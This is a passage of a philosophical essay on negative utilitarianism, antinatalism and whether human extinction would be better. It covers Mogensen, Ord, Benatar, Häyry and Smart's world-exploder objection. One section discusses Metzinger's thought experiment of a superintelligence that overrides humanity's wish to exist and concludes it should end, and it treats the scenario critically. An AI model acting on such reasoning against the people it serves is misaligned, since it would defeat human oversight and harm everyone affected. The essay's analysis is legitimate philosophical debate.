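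Knutsson aims only to show that the idea is harder to refute than critics have assumed, and he succeeds. But that isn't enough to support the ranking. If some experiences might be better than an undisturbed one, then human happiness might have positive value, and a view that counts it as zero might leave out something important.

### Mogensen's derivation

Someone who is sure that happiness is good can still reach the lexical threshold view. Mogensen derives it from five principles about populations, each of which he finds somewhat plausible. Two of them involve lives that fall just short of being worth living, which he calls "lousy".

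- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if a first population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Separability: adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which of them is better.
- The denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
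- Outweighability: however many good lives we add to a population, the result is worse than before if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only lousy.

The first half of the proof shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose the number of tortured lives in the fourth principle is ten billion and, for the sake of argument, that one tortured life is not worse than a million lousy lives.

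1. By completeness, one tortured life is at least as good as a million lousy lives.
2. By separability, we can add a tortured life to both sides. Two tortured lives are then at least as good as one tortured life plus a million lousy lives.
3. We can also add a million lousy lives to both sides of step 1. One tortured life plus a million lousy lives is then at least as good as two million lousy lives.
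4. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million lousy lives.
5. If we keep going in this way, ten billion tortured lives turn out to be at least as good as ten million billion lousy lives.

Step 5 contradicts the fourth principle, so the supposition was false. The same reasoning works for any other number in place of a million.

The second half brings in happiness. Take any population X, and add any group Y of people with good lives. By outweighability, there is some number n of lousy lives that makes the enlarged population worse than X alone. A single tortured life is worse than those n lousy lives, so by separability the population gets worse still if we put the tortured life in their place. In symbols,

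X ≻ X + Y + n[L<sub>lousy</sub>] ≻ X + Y + [L<sub>tortured</sub>]

By transitivity, X alone is better than X with both Y and one tortured person added. The proof does not limit how many people Y contains or how happy they are.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to support human extinction, and he wants to find out what we have to give up to avoid the conclusion. The choices are as follows.

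| Principle given up | What one then has to accept |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | "At least as good as" can hold from a first population to a second and from the second to a third, but not from the first to the third. |
| Separability | Whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. |
| Completeness | Some populations are neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. |
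| Denial of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion | Ten billion lives of agony can be better than a vast number of lives almost worth living, or the two can be impossible to rank. |
| Outweighability | Some lives are so good that adding them makes up for any number of lousy lives. |

Mogensen can't seriously consider giving up transitivity, and he finds separability almost as compelling. Giving up completeness seems reasonable to him but achieves little, because the other principles still imply that there is some number of tortured lives for which no amount of happiness can compensate. He cites an estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> expected future people. Even if the threshold is as high as ten billion tortured lives, the expected number in a population of that size stays below it only if each person's chance of such a life is less than one in a billion billion.

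Someone who gives up the fourth principle can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as some population ethicists already do. They could instead say that the tortured and lousy populations cannot be ranked, but this helps less. Mogensen shows that if they keep the other principles, they must then accept that it would not be worse for all sentient life to vanish at once, provided the future would otherwise contain enough tortured lives.

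That leaves outweighability. Mogensen describes a theory on which each life has two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. We add up each score separately and compare the trivial totals only if the deep totals are equal. Suppose a superb life scores (1, 0) and a lousy life scores (0, −1). One superb life and a billion lousy ones come to (1, −1,000,000,000), which ranks above an empty population at (0, 0). If a tortured life scores (−1, 0), two superb lives more than make up for it. A defender of human survival may find this theory attractive, but would have to accept that a world in which one person flourishes and a billion others would have been slightly better off never existing is better than an empty one.

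Some philosophers think we can see that the threshold view is true without a proof. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child locked in a small room. Some citizens leave when they find out, and many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen thinks readers are reacting to a wrong done to the child. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country, and that the city would have to give up its happiness to rescue her, he no longer judges that this happiness fails to justify leaving her there. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld considers a similar case and reports that such a change does not alter his own intuition.

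### Ord's objections

Ord argues against the threshold view by imagining a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If no step makes an infinite difference, then a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. Some amount of happiness can make up for a pinprick, so some much larger amount can make up for the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the view has to accept a break between two almost identical pains or two almost identical numbers of pinpricks, or accept that no amount of happiness can match some small improvement.

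The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Ord assumes what he needs to prove. If we represent the badness of every pain by an ordinary number and add the numbers up, enough pinpricks must exceed any agony. Someone who holds a lexical view rejects that way of measuring. She can claim that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely worse" or believing in a sharp threshold.

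The objection works against Ord's wording, but his argument doesn't need numbers. Suppose that for every pain in the series, enough cases of the next milder pain would be worse than one case of it. By transitivity, enough pinpricks would then be worse than one agony. A defender of the threshold view who keeps transitivity must reject that supposition for at least one pair of neighbouring pains. The Center suggests that the important line may run between mild discomfort and genuine pain. That is a sensible place for it, but even if nobody can say exactly where discomfort ends, some pain near the line would still have to be worse than any number of barely milder ones.

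Agony might also seem impossible to outweigh because we underestimate how bad it is. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) criticises common survey scales for implying that our most intense experiences are at most ten times as intense as our mildest, and proposes that the real range is vast. If so, an hour of torture could be thousands of times worse than a headache and still be finitely bad. The hypothesis also applies to pleasure, so it would raise the value of the best moments too.

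The objection Ord considers most important resembles Fricke's point about the runner who goes through the rain to see a film. People accept suffering for the sake of happiness all the time, for example when they go to the gym or sprint for the bus to get to the theatre on time. If everyone wanted to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, measured by their effect on wellbeing, a negative utilitarian who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness would have to disapprove, even though everyone would be better off.

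The Center doubts that these are trades of suffering for happiness, because exercise prevents ill health and a person who misses the start of a play may feel embarrassed and regretful. It says that people often choose badly, as smokers do. It adds that classical utilitarianism can also override people's wishes, by requiring them to endure intense suffering for a large enough pleasure even if they would rather go without that pleasure.

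Some ordinary trades are harder to redescribe. Ord imagines someone in a blissful garden who pricks her thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and who finds that the scent more than makes up for the pain. The Center replies that the moment of pain is itself a victim, and that a pleasant moment a second later does nothing for it. But this reasoning makes my pain now and my pleasure in a minute as separate as the pain and pleasure of two strangers. Popper thought it especially wrong to set one man's pain against another's pleasure, whereas the Center's reply treats that case no differently from a trade within one person's life. The reply also makes it irrelevant that the woman herself thinks the scent made up for the pain.

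A weighted negative utilitarian can avoid the conflict if suffering harms a person more than equally intense happiness benefits her. Ord and Fricke both ask what scale suffering and happiness could share, and the Center proposes felt intensity. Benthamite, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes building the happiest possible brain from a fixed number of particles and calling its state one unit of happiness, then using the same number of particles to define a unit of suffering. That gives the weight a meaning, but the choice of unit is arbitrary. If brains can feel suffering more intensely than happiness, the two units won't matter equally to whoever experiences them, even though both are defined by the same number of particles.

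In Ord's remaining thought experiment, the inhabitants of a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, are about to lose almost all their happiness. They won't suffer, but they will be left with lives of muzak and potatoes. On the strict view, it doesn't matter whether anyone prevents this. On the lexical view it does matter, but it would still be better to leave everyone with muzak and potatoes than to let one inhabitant prick her thumb.

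The Center suspects that people are reacting largely to words like "threat" and "loss", because in real life they mind losing things. It asks us to imagine that nothing exists yet and to choose between creating a world of bliss and creating a world of perfectly untroubled people. It sees no clear mistake in choosing the untroubled world. This version removes a distraction, and people who share Gloor's view of contentment may well agree. But the strict view also implies that there is no reason to prefer the blissful world, so anyone who prefers it even slightly still disagrees with that view.

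Ord also thinks that negative utilitarians must regard an ordinary person's death as wonderful news, since it ends all her future suffering. The Center answers that, on the hedonistic version, an earlier death is at most less bad than the alternative, and only if we ignore everything she does for others. On preference-based versions, her thwarted wish to live is bad in itself.

Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without mentioning published work that challenges them. More recently, Johan Gustafsson has conceded that many standard objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and has looked for new objections that don't. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* argues that his new cases also have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and that these are worse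 than the originals.

### Could extinction cost something other than happiness?

The arguments so far concern pleasure and pain. Mogensen notes that we may have powerful reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how we rank populations, and cites Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. He thinks that many people in either situation would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist, for example, might see no point in starting a decades-long search for a cancer cure. If Scheffler is right, many of the things we value depend on people living after us, even though we will never meet them.

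A negative utilitarian can agree that the last generations might be miserable and count their despair as a harm of extinction. But after they have died, nobody is left to find life pointless. Scheffler's argument therefore gives living people a reason to want humanity to continue, but it doesn't show that an empty universe is worse in itself. It is also unclear how much unfeeling successors would comfort the last generations. A mathematician might be glad that machines would one day finish her proof, but a cook who hands down his grandmother's recipes would have nobody to taste them.

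Hans Jonas made a more direct claim in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), that our first duty is to ensure that humanity continues to exist. In his view, we owe this to the idea of humanity, as the kind of being that can take responsibility for others, and not to particular future people, because someone who never exists has no right to be born. If such beings disappeared, he thought, responsibility would disappear with them, however little anyone suffered.

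Someone with a suffering-focused view may argue that we value responsible people because vulnerable beings need them, so their absence from an empty universe would be no loss. Jonas would disagree, because he thought that the existence of beings with purposes is better than their absence, whether or not they are useful. If he is right, human survival has a value that the formulas for happiness and suffering leave out. That value would reverse the ranking on some weighted views, but not on a lexical view, where no other value can outweigh a reduction in suffering.

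### What people say when asked

Many of these arguments end in an appeal to intuition, so it matters how common the intuitions are. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites work by Lucius Caviola and colleagues as a sign that many ordinary people give suffering more weight than happiness. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), by Caviola, Mogensen and others, reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In three of the experiments, participants thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall.

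This supports a weight above 1 for suffering, but not the claim that happiness can't compensate, which implies that no number of happy people would be enough. Participants also thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, whereas on Gloor's view of experience and Fehige's view of preferences, creating a happy person is at best neutral. Other answers suggest some caution about relying on such intuitions. Participants judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare. They gave more weight to total welfare when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

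Stefan Schubert, Caviola and Nadira Faber tested attitudes to extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students. They adapted Parfit's three-way comparison, with 80 percent of people dying in the middle case. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, with extinction as the worst, then said which difference was greater. People who see extinction as uniquely bad should choose the difference between 80 and 100 percent of people dying. The researchers gave each group a different description, with these results in a British sample.

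| What the group considered | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| The basic human case | 23% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% |
| Sterilisation instead of killing | 47% |
| The human case, with a reminder to think about the long term | 50% |
| The human case, with a utopian future for any survivors | 77% |

Most people in the basic case seem to have focused on the deaths themselves. When sterilisation replaced killing, so that nobody died, about twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad. These results suggest that many people find the loss of a future like the present less terrible than philosophers such as Parfit believed, though not that they would welcome extinction.

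The biggest change came with the utopian future, in which people would suffer far less and be much happier than today. A suffering-focused view can explain part of that result, since a future with little suffering gives less reason to prefer that nobody exists. Classical utilitarianism can explain it equally well by the additional happiness. The description changed both at once, so the experiment can't show which of them the participants cared about.

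## Does antinatalism lead to the same ranking?

Antinatalists usually ask whether being born was good or bad for a particular person, whereas negative utilitarians compare worlds by how much suffering each contains. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out as a result. Unlike Knutsson, he accepts that pleasure is good for those who have it, so he needs another reason why a life full of pleasure isn't worth starting.

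### The asymmetry between pain and pleasure

Benatar compares a scenario in which a person exists with one in which the same person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, unless somebody is deprived of it |

Benatar explains in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics, that the judgements in the last column are comparisons. The absence of pain is "good", meaning better than the pain in the other scenario, and the absence of pleasure is "not bad", meaning no worse than the pleasure in the other scenario. So never existing has an advantage in the first row, and existing has no advantage in the second. The amounts of pleasure and pain make no difference. The philosopher David Boonin imagines a Lucky Child who will have a million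 units of pleasure and only a hundred of pain, and Benatar thinks that being created harms even this child.

The bottom right cell is the controversial one. Benatar defends it with four judgements that he thinks most people share. We have a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to refrain for the child's sake. Parents can regret having a suffering child for that child's sake, but nobody can regret not having a happy child for that child's sake. And we are sad about people who suffer in distant countries, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Benatar argues that his asymmetry best explains all four.

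Other philosophers offer different explanations. Thaddeus Metz suggests that we may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this only restates the judgement about duties, and that Metz doesn't explain the uninhabited island. Rivka Weinberg, who thinks Benatar's conclusion is probably right but hasn't found an argument that supports it, appeals to the fact that only those who exist have interests. Creating a miserable child harms somebody's interests, whereas failing to create a happy child harms nobody's.

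Benatar replies that Weinberg looks only at what happens when people break the supposed duties. If people fulfil the duties, the happy child exists and benefits, while the miserable child doesn't exist and so can't benefit. Judged by these results, people would have a duty to create the happy child but no duty to avoid creating the miserable one. A natural answer is that breaking a duty ought to leave somebody with a complaint. Benatar considers a similar answer on Boonin's behalf and says it begs the question. He also objects that a principle about duties can't explain why the empty island doesn't sadden us. But it isn't obvious that one principle has to explain all four judgements, and explaining the duties by complaints doesn't imply that birth harms everyone.

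Benatar illustrates the second row with two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy has no capacity for quick recovery, but he never falls ill, so he is no worse off without it. Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is only useful to people who get ill, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar replies that "good in itself" could mean either that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. He accepts only the first. To make the second look bizarre, he invents the shmersons, who would get a lot of pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears if they existed. Hardly anyone thinks the universe is worse because shmersons don't exist.

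The shmerson example can be reversed with imaginary creatures who would be in agony whenever it rained. It seems about as odd to say that the universe is better because they don't exist. If pleasure is only good for those who exist, then pain is presumably only bad for those who exist, and an uninhabited planet is no better for being free of it. Benatar says we should judge the absence of pain by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would have had an interest in her pleasures too. He can only treat the two differently by relying on the four everyday judgements, so his case is no stronger than his claim that his view explains them best.

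In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) thinks that most critics attack the wrong part of the argument. Draper accepts the asymmetry but denies that it implies it is better never to exist. For example, one can agree that nobody needs to mourn the pleasures of people who were never born, and still count those pleasures when deciding whether a life would be worth starting.

### Are lives worse than people judge?

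Benatar concedes that the asymmetry isn't enough to establish antinatalism, because it doesn't show how great the harm of coming into existence is. If that harm were no worse than a pinprick, the parents' wish for a child might easily justify it. He therefore gives an independent argument about the quality of human life.

He first argues that people are bad at judging how well their lives go. Most are too optimistic. They also adapt to misfortune, soon rating their lives almost as highly as before even if nothing has improved. And they compare themselves with others, so they tend to overlook hardships that everyone shares. He then describes the many bad things these ratings leave out. Finally, he compares having children to playing Russian roulette with the gun aimed at someone else. He argues that even someone who trusts the ratings should worry about procreation, because any child may suffer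 something terrible.

Brooke Alan Trisel objects that much of the evidence that people are optimistic comes from American undergraduates. Benatar cites a review by Margaret Matlin and David Stang, who found the same tendency to remember pleasant events in studies of other groups, including children and mill workers. Trisel also mentions research in which Japanese participants were less optimistic about their futures. Benatar answers that they might still be too positive about the past or the present. The two also disagree about a World Health Organization study in which 22 percent of primary care patients had experienced persistent pain in the previous year. Trisel stresses the 78 percent who had not, while Benatar points out that the risk over a whole lifetime must be much higher.

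The evidence supports the claim that people overrate their lives, but it doesn't show by how much. Someone who rates her life at 8 out of 10 when it is really a 6 is biased but still has a good life. Adaptation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who loses the use of her legs and is cheerful again two years later may have made no mistake about how she feels. Benatar can say that her life is still worse than she thinks only if something besides her feelings affects how good it is. That may be so, but her adaptation would still reduce the felt suffering that most negative utilitarians care about.

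### From harmed people to ranked worlds

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar argues that there should be no people. He would call it overpopulation even if only one person had ever lived, because he thinks even one serious harm is too many. He adds that it would be better if there were no more conscious life of any kind.

Benatar gets from harmed individuals to this ranking by using what Parfit called a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what they do to particular people. On the version he prefers, an outcome is worse for people if it is either worse for them than the alternative or simply bad for them. Humanity's survival would be bad for everyone yet to be born, while an empty universe would be bad for no one because nobody would be in it.

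This works as long as only one option causes harm. But suppose everyone stops having children tomorrow. Nobody new is harmed, but people who are now young will grow old with no one to grow their food or look after them. Either choice therefore harms someone, and Benatar acknowledges that his preferred principle doesn't settle which is worse. We would have to compare the sizes of the harms. He considers principles that do this, but suspects that they are really impersonal views, on which the amount of harm matters but not who suffers it. If we add up the harm and prefer the smaller total, we are very close to strict negative utilitarianism.

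Benatar also treats the suffering-free sentient future much as a strict negative utilitarian does. In a reply to him, Brown quotes his statement that a life with only good in it is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing. By that standard, a world of untroubled, joyful people is no better than a world of unfeeling machines. Benatar doubts that we can imagine lives with nothing bad in them, since a life with few pleasures would be tedious and a short one would end too soon. But his theory must still cover how such lives compare with others, and Brown argues that it gives dubious results.

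A simple case shows how it can go wrong. Suppose a woman could have either of two lives. One contains 900 units of pleasure and a single pinprick, and the other contains 100 units of pleasure and no pain.

1. Never existing is better than the life with the pinprick, according to the asymmetry.
2. The life with the pinprick is better for her than the life with much less pleasure, as almost anyone would agree.
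3. So never existing should be better than the life with less pleasure.
4. But that life contains nothing bad, so according to Benatar never existing is not better than it.

Benatar could say that pleasure can make up for pain when we compare two lives somebody might lead, but not when we decide whether to start a life. He suggests a distinction like this in his reply to Weinberg. The distinction avoids the contradiction, but which of two outcomes is better would then depend on the kind of choice we face, so there would no longer be a single ranking of worlds.

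If antinatalists do rank the worlds, they may also have to accept that extinction is obligatory and survival wrong. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, notes that this follows from antinatalism if we evaluate choices by how good their outcomes are, even if all the additional people were happy and their existence made nobody else worse off. An antinatalist can avoid this conclusion by denying that we must always choose the better outcome.

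### Building the machines and ending human lives

Benatar applies his argument to all sentient beings, which he describes as subjects and not merely objects. A non-conscious machine is only an object, so switching it on can neither harm nor benefit it. Antinatalism therefore provides no objection to a civilization of such machines, but also no reason to build one. If the machines might be sentient, Benatar's argument would count against creating them just as it counts against having children.

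Antinatalism also doesn't imply that anyone may kill the people who already exist. According to Torres, Benatar distinguishes between killing-extinction and dying-extinction. Roughly, in a killing-extinction, humanity ends against people's will, for example because somebody releases a deadly virus. In a dying-extinction, people choose not to have children and the last generation dies out. Benatar considers only the second morally acceptable.

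He can condemn killing because a living person, unlike one who never exists, can be deprived of things. He holds that no life is worth starting but some are worth continuing. A rough parallel is someone who wishes she had never bought a ticket to a long, dull film but, after two hours, still wants to see the ending.

This distinction may not fit his pessimism. Leak's *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (2026) examines two reasons Benatar gives for thinking that death is bad: it deprives a person of the good things in life, and it annihilates her. If most lives are as bad as Benatar believes, death may often spare people more than it takes from them, so deprivation gives only limited support to the claim that death is bad. Annihilation would then have to be bad in itself to supply the rest. The title of Timmerman's *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You* (2021) states the opposite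 view.

An antinatalist can also oppose killing on the grounds that people have a right not to be killed, without deciding how bad death is. But such a right does not change the ranking of the end states.

Torres suggests that Benatar would call humanity's absence good, whereas Knutsson calls it only better than the alternative. But in explaining his asymmetry, Benatar says that the absence of pain in someone who never exists has no value of its own and is good only in the sense of being better than the pain. If so, he and Knutsson agree more closely than Torres supposes.

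### Phased extinction

The end of humanity would be hard on the last people even if nobody killed them. If no children were born, a shrinking number of workers would have to support a growing share of old people. Eventually there would be too few people for ordinary company. Benatar gives the example of Eve, who would be left alone after Adam died if they had no children.

He therefore considers phased extinction, in which people have some children, but fewer in each generation. He compares a population that stops reproducing at once with one that has children at about 75 percent of the replacement rate. Being born harms the new children, but they make life less bad for people who already exist. On a principle that minimises total harm, having them is acceptable if it prevents more harm than it causes.

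The answer can depend on how many generations we count. In an invented example, if 60 people stopped having children at once, each would suffer 10 extra units of harm, or 600 in all. They could avoid this by having 20 children, whose lives would each contain 25 units of harm, or 500 in all, so having the children looks slightly better. But if those 20 are the last generation, they too will grow old alone, which adds 200 units and brings the total to 700. Benatar simplifies his comparison by counting only one new generation, and says that a full assessment would have to include everyone up to the last person.

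Some antinatalists may object to such calculations altogether, because people who have a child to look after them in old age harm the child for their own benefit. Benatar mentions the view that this treats the child as a mere means, and that preventing an equal amount of harm to others would not be enough to justify it. If non-conscious machines could grow the food and nurse the old, there would be less reason to create another generation of carers, although people might still be lonely without younger company.

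Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticises Benatar for treating the final people as statistical units. His diagrams show them as a single block, although people differ enormously in their access to the essentials of life. This is a fair complaint about the transition to extinction. A rich country could probably cope with the loss of its young workers for longer than a poor one, so two plans with the same total harm could distribute it very differently. The complaint doesn't affect the comparison of the end states, because nobody is left in an empty universe to be treated unfairly. Benatar doesn't expect anybody to follow such a plan, and thinks people might choose to reduce their numbers but never with the aim of dying out.

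Nineteenth-century German pessimists asked whether humanity should end. Schopenhauer wondered whether the human race would continue if people had children on the basis of reason alone, and Benatar opens his chapter on extinction with this question. Schopenhauer's remedy was for individuals to renounce their desires. Eduard von Hartmann, in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), thought this would achieve too little, because the blind will behind the world would produce new creatures. He hoped that humanity would one day become enlightened enough to end the whole process by a common decision. Philipp Mainländer was closer to today's antinatalists. Torres reports that he argued everyone should refuse to have children, though he also considered suicide acceptable.

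### Häyry's second basic need

Benatar's approach protects existing people by distinguishing between starting a life and continuing one. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to protect them by changing negative utilitarianism. Critics since Smart have argued that the theory could give someone a duty to destroy humanity, and Häyry wants to avoid that conclusion while keeping the theory's focus on what is bad.

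Häyry proposes two fundamental needs, the need not to suffer and the need to direct one's own life. He holds that frustrating the second is as bad as suffering, and bad apart from any suffering it causes. Happiness still doesn't count. He uses a series of questions to determine whether anyone has a duty to prevent a given frustration.

1. Does the situation frustrate somebody's fundamental needs? If not, it creates no duty.
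2. Does that person or group accept the frustration? If so, others have no duty to prevent it.
3. Can they avoid it themselves? If so, it would be wise for them to do so, but they don't have a moral duty.
4. If they can't, would helping them frustrate anyone else's fundamental needs? If not, others have a duty to help. If so, the theory leaves the decision to a wider ethical inquiry.

Häyry imagines a Big Red Button that would make humanity disappear instantly. On his version of negative utilitarianism, nobody has a duty to press it, because humanity can choose to accept the suffering and continue, and that choice is decisive. People who disagree may leave but may not decide for everyone else. If all humans agreed to die out, doing so would be rational but still not a duty. He assumes that wild animals also want to survive, which is a reason not to wipe them out to end their suffering.

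Häyry's theory therefore blocks the duty but keeps the preference for extinction. He writes that humanity would be wise to aim for its own extinction, and he knows of no other way to stop suffering. A world of non-conscious machines, in which nobody has either need, would presumably contain nothing he counts as bad.

Häyry's treatment of future people also has a gap. When a couple wants a child, he counts the child's future suffering and loss of freedom separately, and concludes that the couple has a strong initial duty not to reproduce, although the final decision needs further inquiry. But in the case of the button, he treats humanity as a single agent that accepts its own frustrations. Most of the people who will bear those frustrations haven't been born and can't accept them. If he counted these people separately too, the choice to continue would no longer settle the matter. The decision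 about the button would also need further inquiry, which could still forbid pressing it even though the theory itself would not.

In *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, the antinatalist philosopher Karim Akerma argues that the reform is unnecessary because suffering has never meant only physical pain in the utilitarian tradition. People suffer when others override their wishes, so a theory about suffering already takes autonomy into account. Akerma is right about the tradition but unfair to Häyry, who speaks of "pain and anguish" and acknowledges that losing one's autonomy can cause both.

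Their real disagreement is about violations that nobody feels. Akerma describes a man who is suffering on a desert island and has written in his diary that he wants to live. Akerma thinks killing him instantly would do no harm if nobody ever found out. He says the same of a scientist who makes the Earth vanish in a thousandth of a second. He concludes that killing one person in a robbery is more reprehensible than instantly abolishing the human race, because the robbery leaves behind people who suffer. He admits this seems grotesque and says he wouldn't press a button to do it himself, partly because it might not work.

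Häyry's theory implies that the killing on the island is wrong, because it frustrates the man's need to direct his own life whether or not he notices. Most people would probably agree with Häyry. But as Akerma's objection shows, they must then accept that something can be bad for a person without ever affecting how she feels, and many negative utilitarians adopted their theory because they doubted this.

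### A superintelligence that becomes antinatalist

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligent machine that knows far more than humanity and reasons better about ethics. It is benevolent and fully respects the values people gave it. After studying people and their values, it concludes that no more beings like them should come into existence.

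It reaches this conclusion from several premises. The first is the empirical claim that conscious creatures on Earth suffer and have their preferences frustrated much more often than they could ever discover themselves, and that they hardly ever achieve even a neutral balance over their lives. Metzinger, like Benatar, attributes their failure to see this to self-deception, which he thinks evolution built into their nervous systems.

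The machine also finds that suffering is more than the opposite of joy. Someone in pain feels an urgent need for change and may lose her sense of control and the coherence of her self. Metzinger thinks that people dimly recognise this urgency when they judge it more important to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier. The machine infers that, by people's own standards, minimising suffering matters more than maximising happiness. It also reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing, and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet.

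People would reject this conclusion because of what Metzinger calls existence bias. They will do almost anything to stay alive, even when it is irrational, because evolution has made survival their default goal. He connects this with the Buddhist idea of a craving for existence. The machine has no such bias, so it could also end its own existence if it saw good reason to. The scenario might therefore lead to an empty universe rather than a lasting machine civilization.

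Metzinger wants to show that a superior moral reasoner could conceivably become antinatalist out of compassion, without any malfunction. He stresses that he isn't predicting this scenario and assigns no probability to it. He thinks there are no moral facts for the machine to discover, and that it only tries to make people's existing values consistent. He leaves open whether the machine would see non-existence as ideal or merely as the lesser evil, and whether it would give suffering absolute or only relative priority.

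Existence bias plausibly explains why people cling to life, but it doesn't show that their lives are bad. A strong urge to survive would have helped happy and unhappy creatures alike. Evolution also made pain feel urgent, since animals that ignored injuries tended to die of them. If we distrust our love of life because it helped our ancestors survive, we have a similar reason to distrust the feeling that suffering matters more than joy. Metzinger would need a further reason to keep one intuition and discard the other.

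Metzinger grants that the empirical premise may be false, or that people could make it false. In his Scenario 2, meditation, new drugs or brain technology make human lives worth living, perhaps with the machine's help. The machine might even free people from the contrast between pleasure and pain. But even if every human became a "vegan Buddha", he writes, wild animals would still suffer, and perhaps not even a superintelligence could free them. Metzinger, who has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, also asks whether anyone could build a conscious machine that reliably doesn't suffer.

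In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor finds the idea of existence bias convincing in many respects, but he objects that the result depends on how the machine's makers specify "ethics". They can't just tell it to work out what is right, because people mean different things by that and often have no precise meaning in mind. If the machine infers values from what people actually choose, it will never conclude that their wish to survive is a bias, since it treats their choices as the standard. If it works out what they would want with more information and fewer inconsistencies, its makers still have to decide how to resolve the inconsistencies, and different methods may give different answers.

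The machine's makers would therefore have to allow for an antinatalist conclusion that most people reject, or the machine could not reach it. Gloor asks whether they should. If they rule it out, they can't learn whether their attachment to existence is a mistake. If they don't, the machine may reach a conclusion that has little to do with what anybody cares about. He thinks people might accept its conclusion if it could persuade them by honest argument alone.

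Gloor's objection applies equally to a machine that endorses human survival. Its makers might have treated the wish to live as an axiom, in which case the machine would only be repeating their assumption. So the thought experiment can't establish whether antinatalism is correct, but it can still help people notice which of their values they wouldn't give up in response to any argument.

Gloor favours a future like Scenario 2. He wants a vision that people with many different values can support, that contains comparatively little suffering, and that wouldn't turn into a catastrophe if something went slightly wrong. He thinks the need for broad support probably rules out universal antinatalism. He would also tolerate some suffering, such as the fear and aching muscles of people who want to go rock climbing. A strict negative utilitarian has to rank such a future slightly below an empty universe.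 Gloor replies that people who want to reduce suffering should compare this future with other likely futures, some of which contain astronomical amounts of suffering.

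## Does the world-exploder objection refute the ranking?

If a world with less suffering is always better, then anyone who could end all life painlessly seems to have a duty to do it. Many philosophers reject negative utilitarianism because they find this conclusion monstrous. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, calls this the most common argument against the theory.

### The ruler with the weapon

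In his two-page version of the objection, *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. He admits that the example is fanciful, though less so than it would once have seemed.

1. If the ruler doesn't use the weapon, the people now alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
2. If he uses it, they will not suffer at all.
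3. Using it therefore reduces suffering, so negative utilitarianism makes it his duty.
4. But using it would be wicked.
5. So negative utilitarianism is mistaken.

The first premise is very hard to deny. A single toothache among billions of otherwise cheerful people would make it true, even if life were good on the whole. The premise also leaves out the suffering of future generations.

Smart thinks a utilitarian who counts happiness can explain why the ruler acts wickedly, because many of the lives he destroys would probably have contained a good deal of enjoyment. A negative utilitarian can't give this explanation.

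He then applies the theory to a single murder. If only suffering counts, a painless killing benefits the victim. To the objection that the family will grieve and may lose a breadwinner, and that a society without a rule against murder would be chaotic and miserable, Smart answers that the mourners ought to be glad for the dead man and that the state could prevent chaos by licensing murders. The killing needn't even be painless, since a man's future illnesses and toothaches will usually outweigh the brief pain of a dagger in his back. Ord similarly thinks a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the whole world, even violently, because the violence would cause less suffering than everyday life.

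Popper listed two other principles besides reducing suffering, so Smart asks whether the ruler, whom he calls the "benevolent world-exploder", would violate them. A man who kills everyone without asking could well count as intolerant or tyrannical. Smart gives two reasons why this doesn't rescue the theory.

His first reason is that we can justify tolerance and resistance to tyranny by their effects. For example, even a benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but the weapon would leave no one to suffer that misery. In a remark quoted by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Popper partly supports this reading by describing the fight against tyranny as essentially an attempt to safeguard his other principles. But tolerance is one of those principles, and the remark doesn't reduce it to a means of preventing misery.

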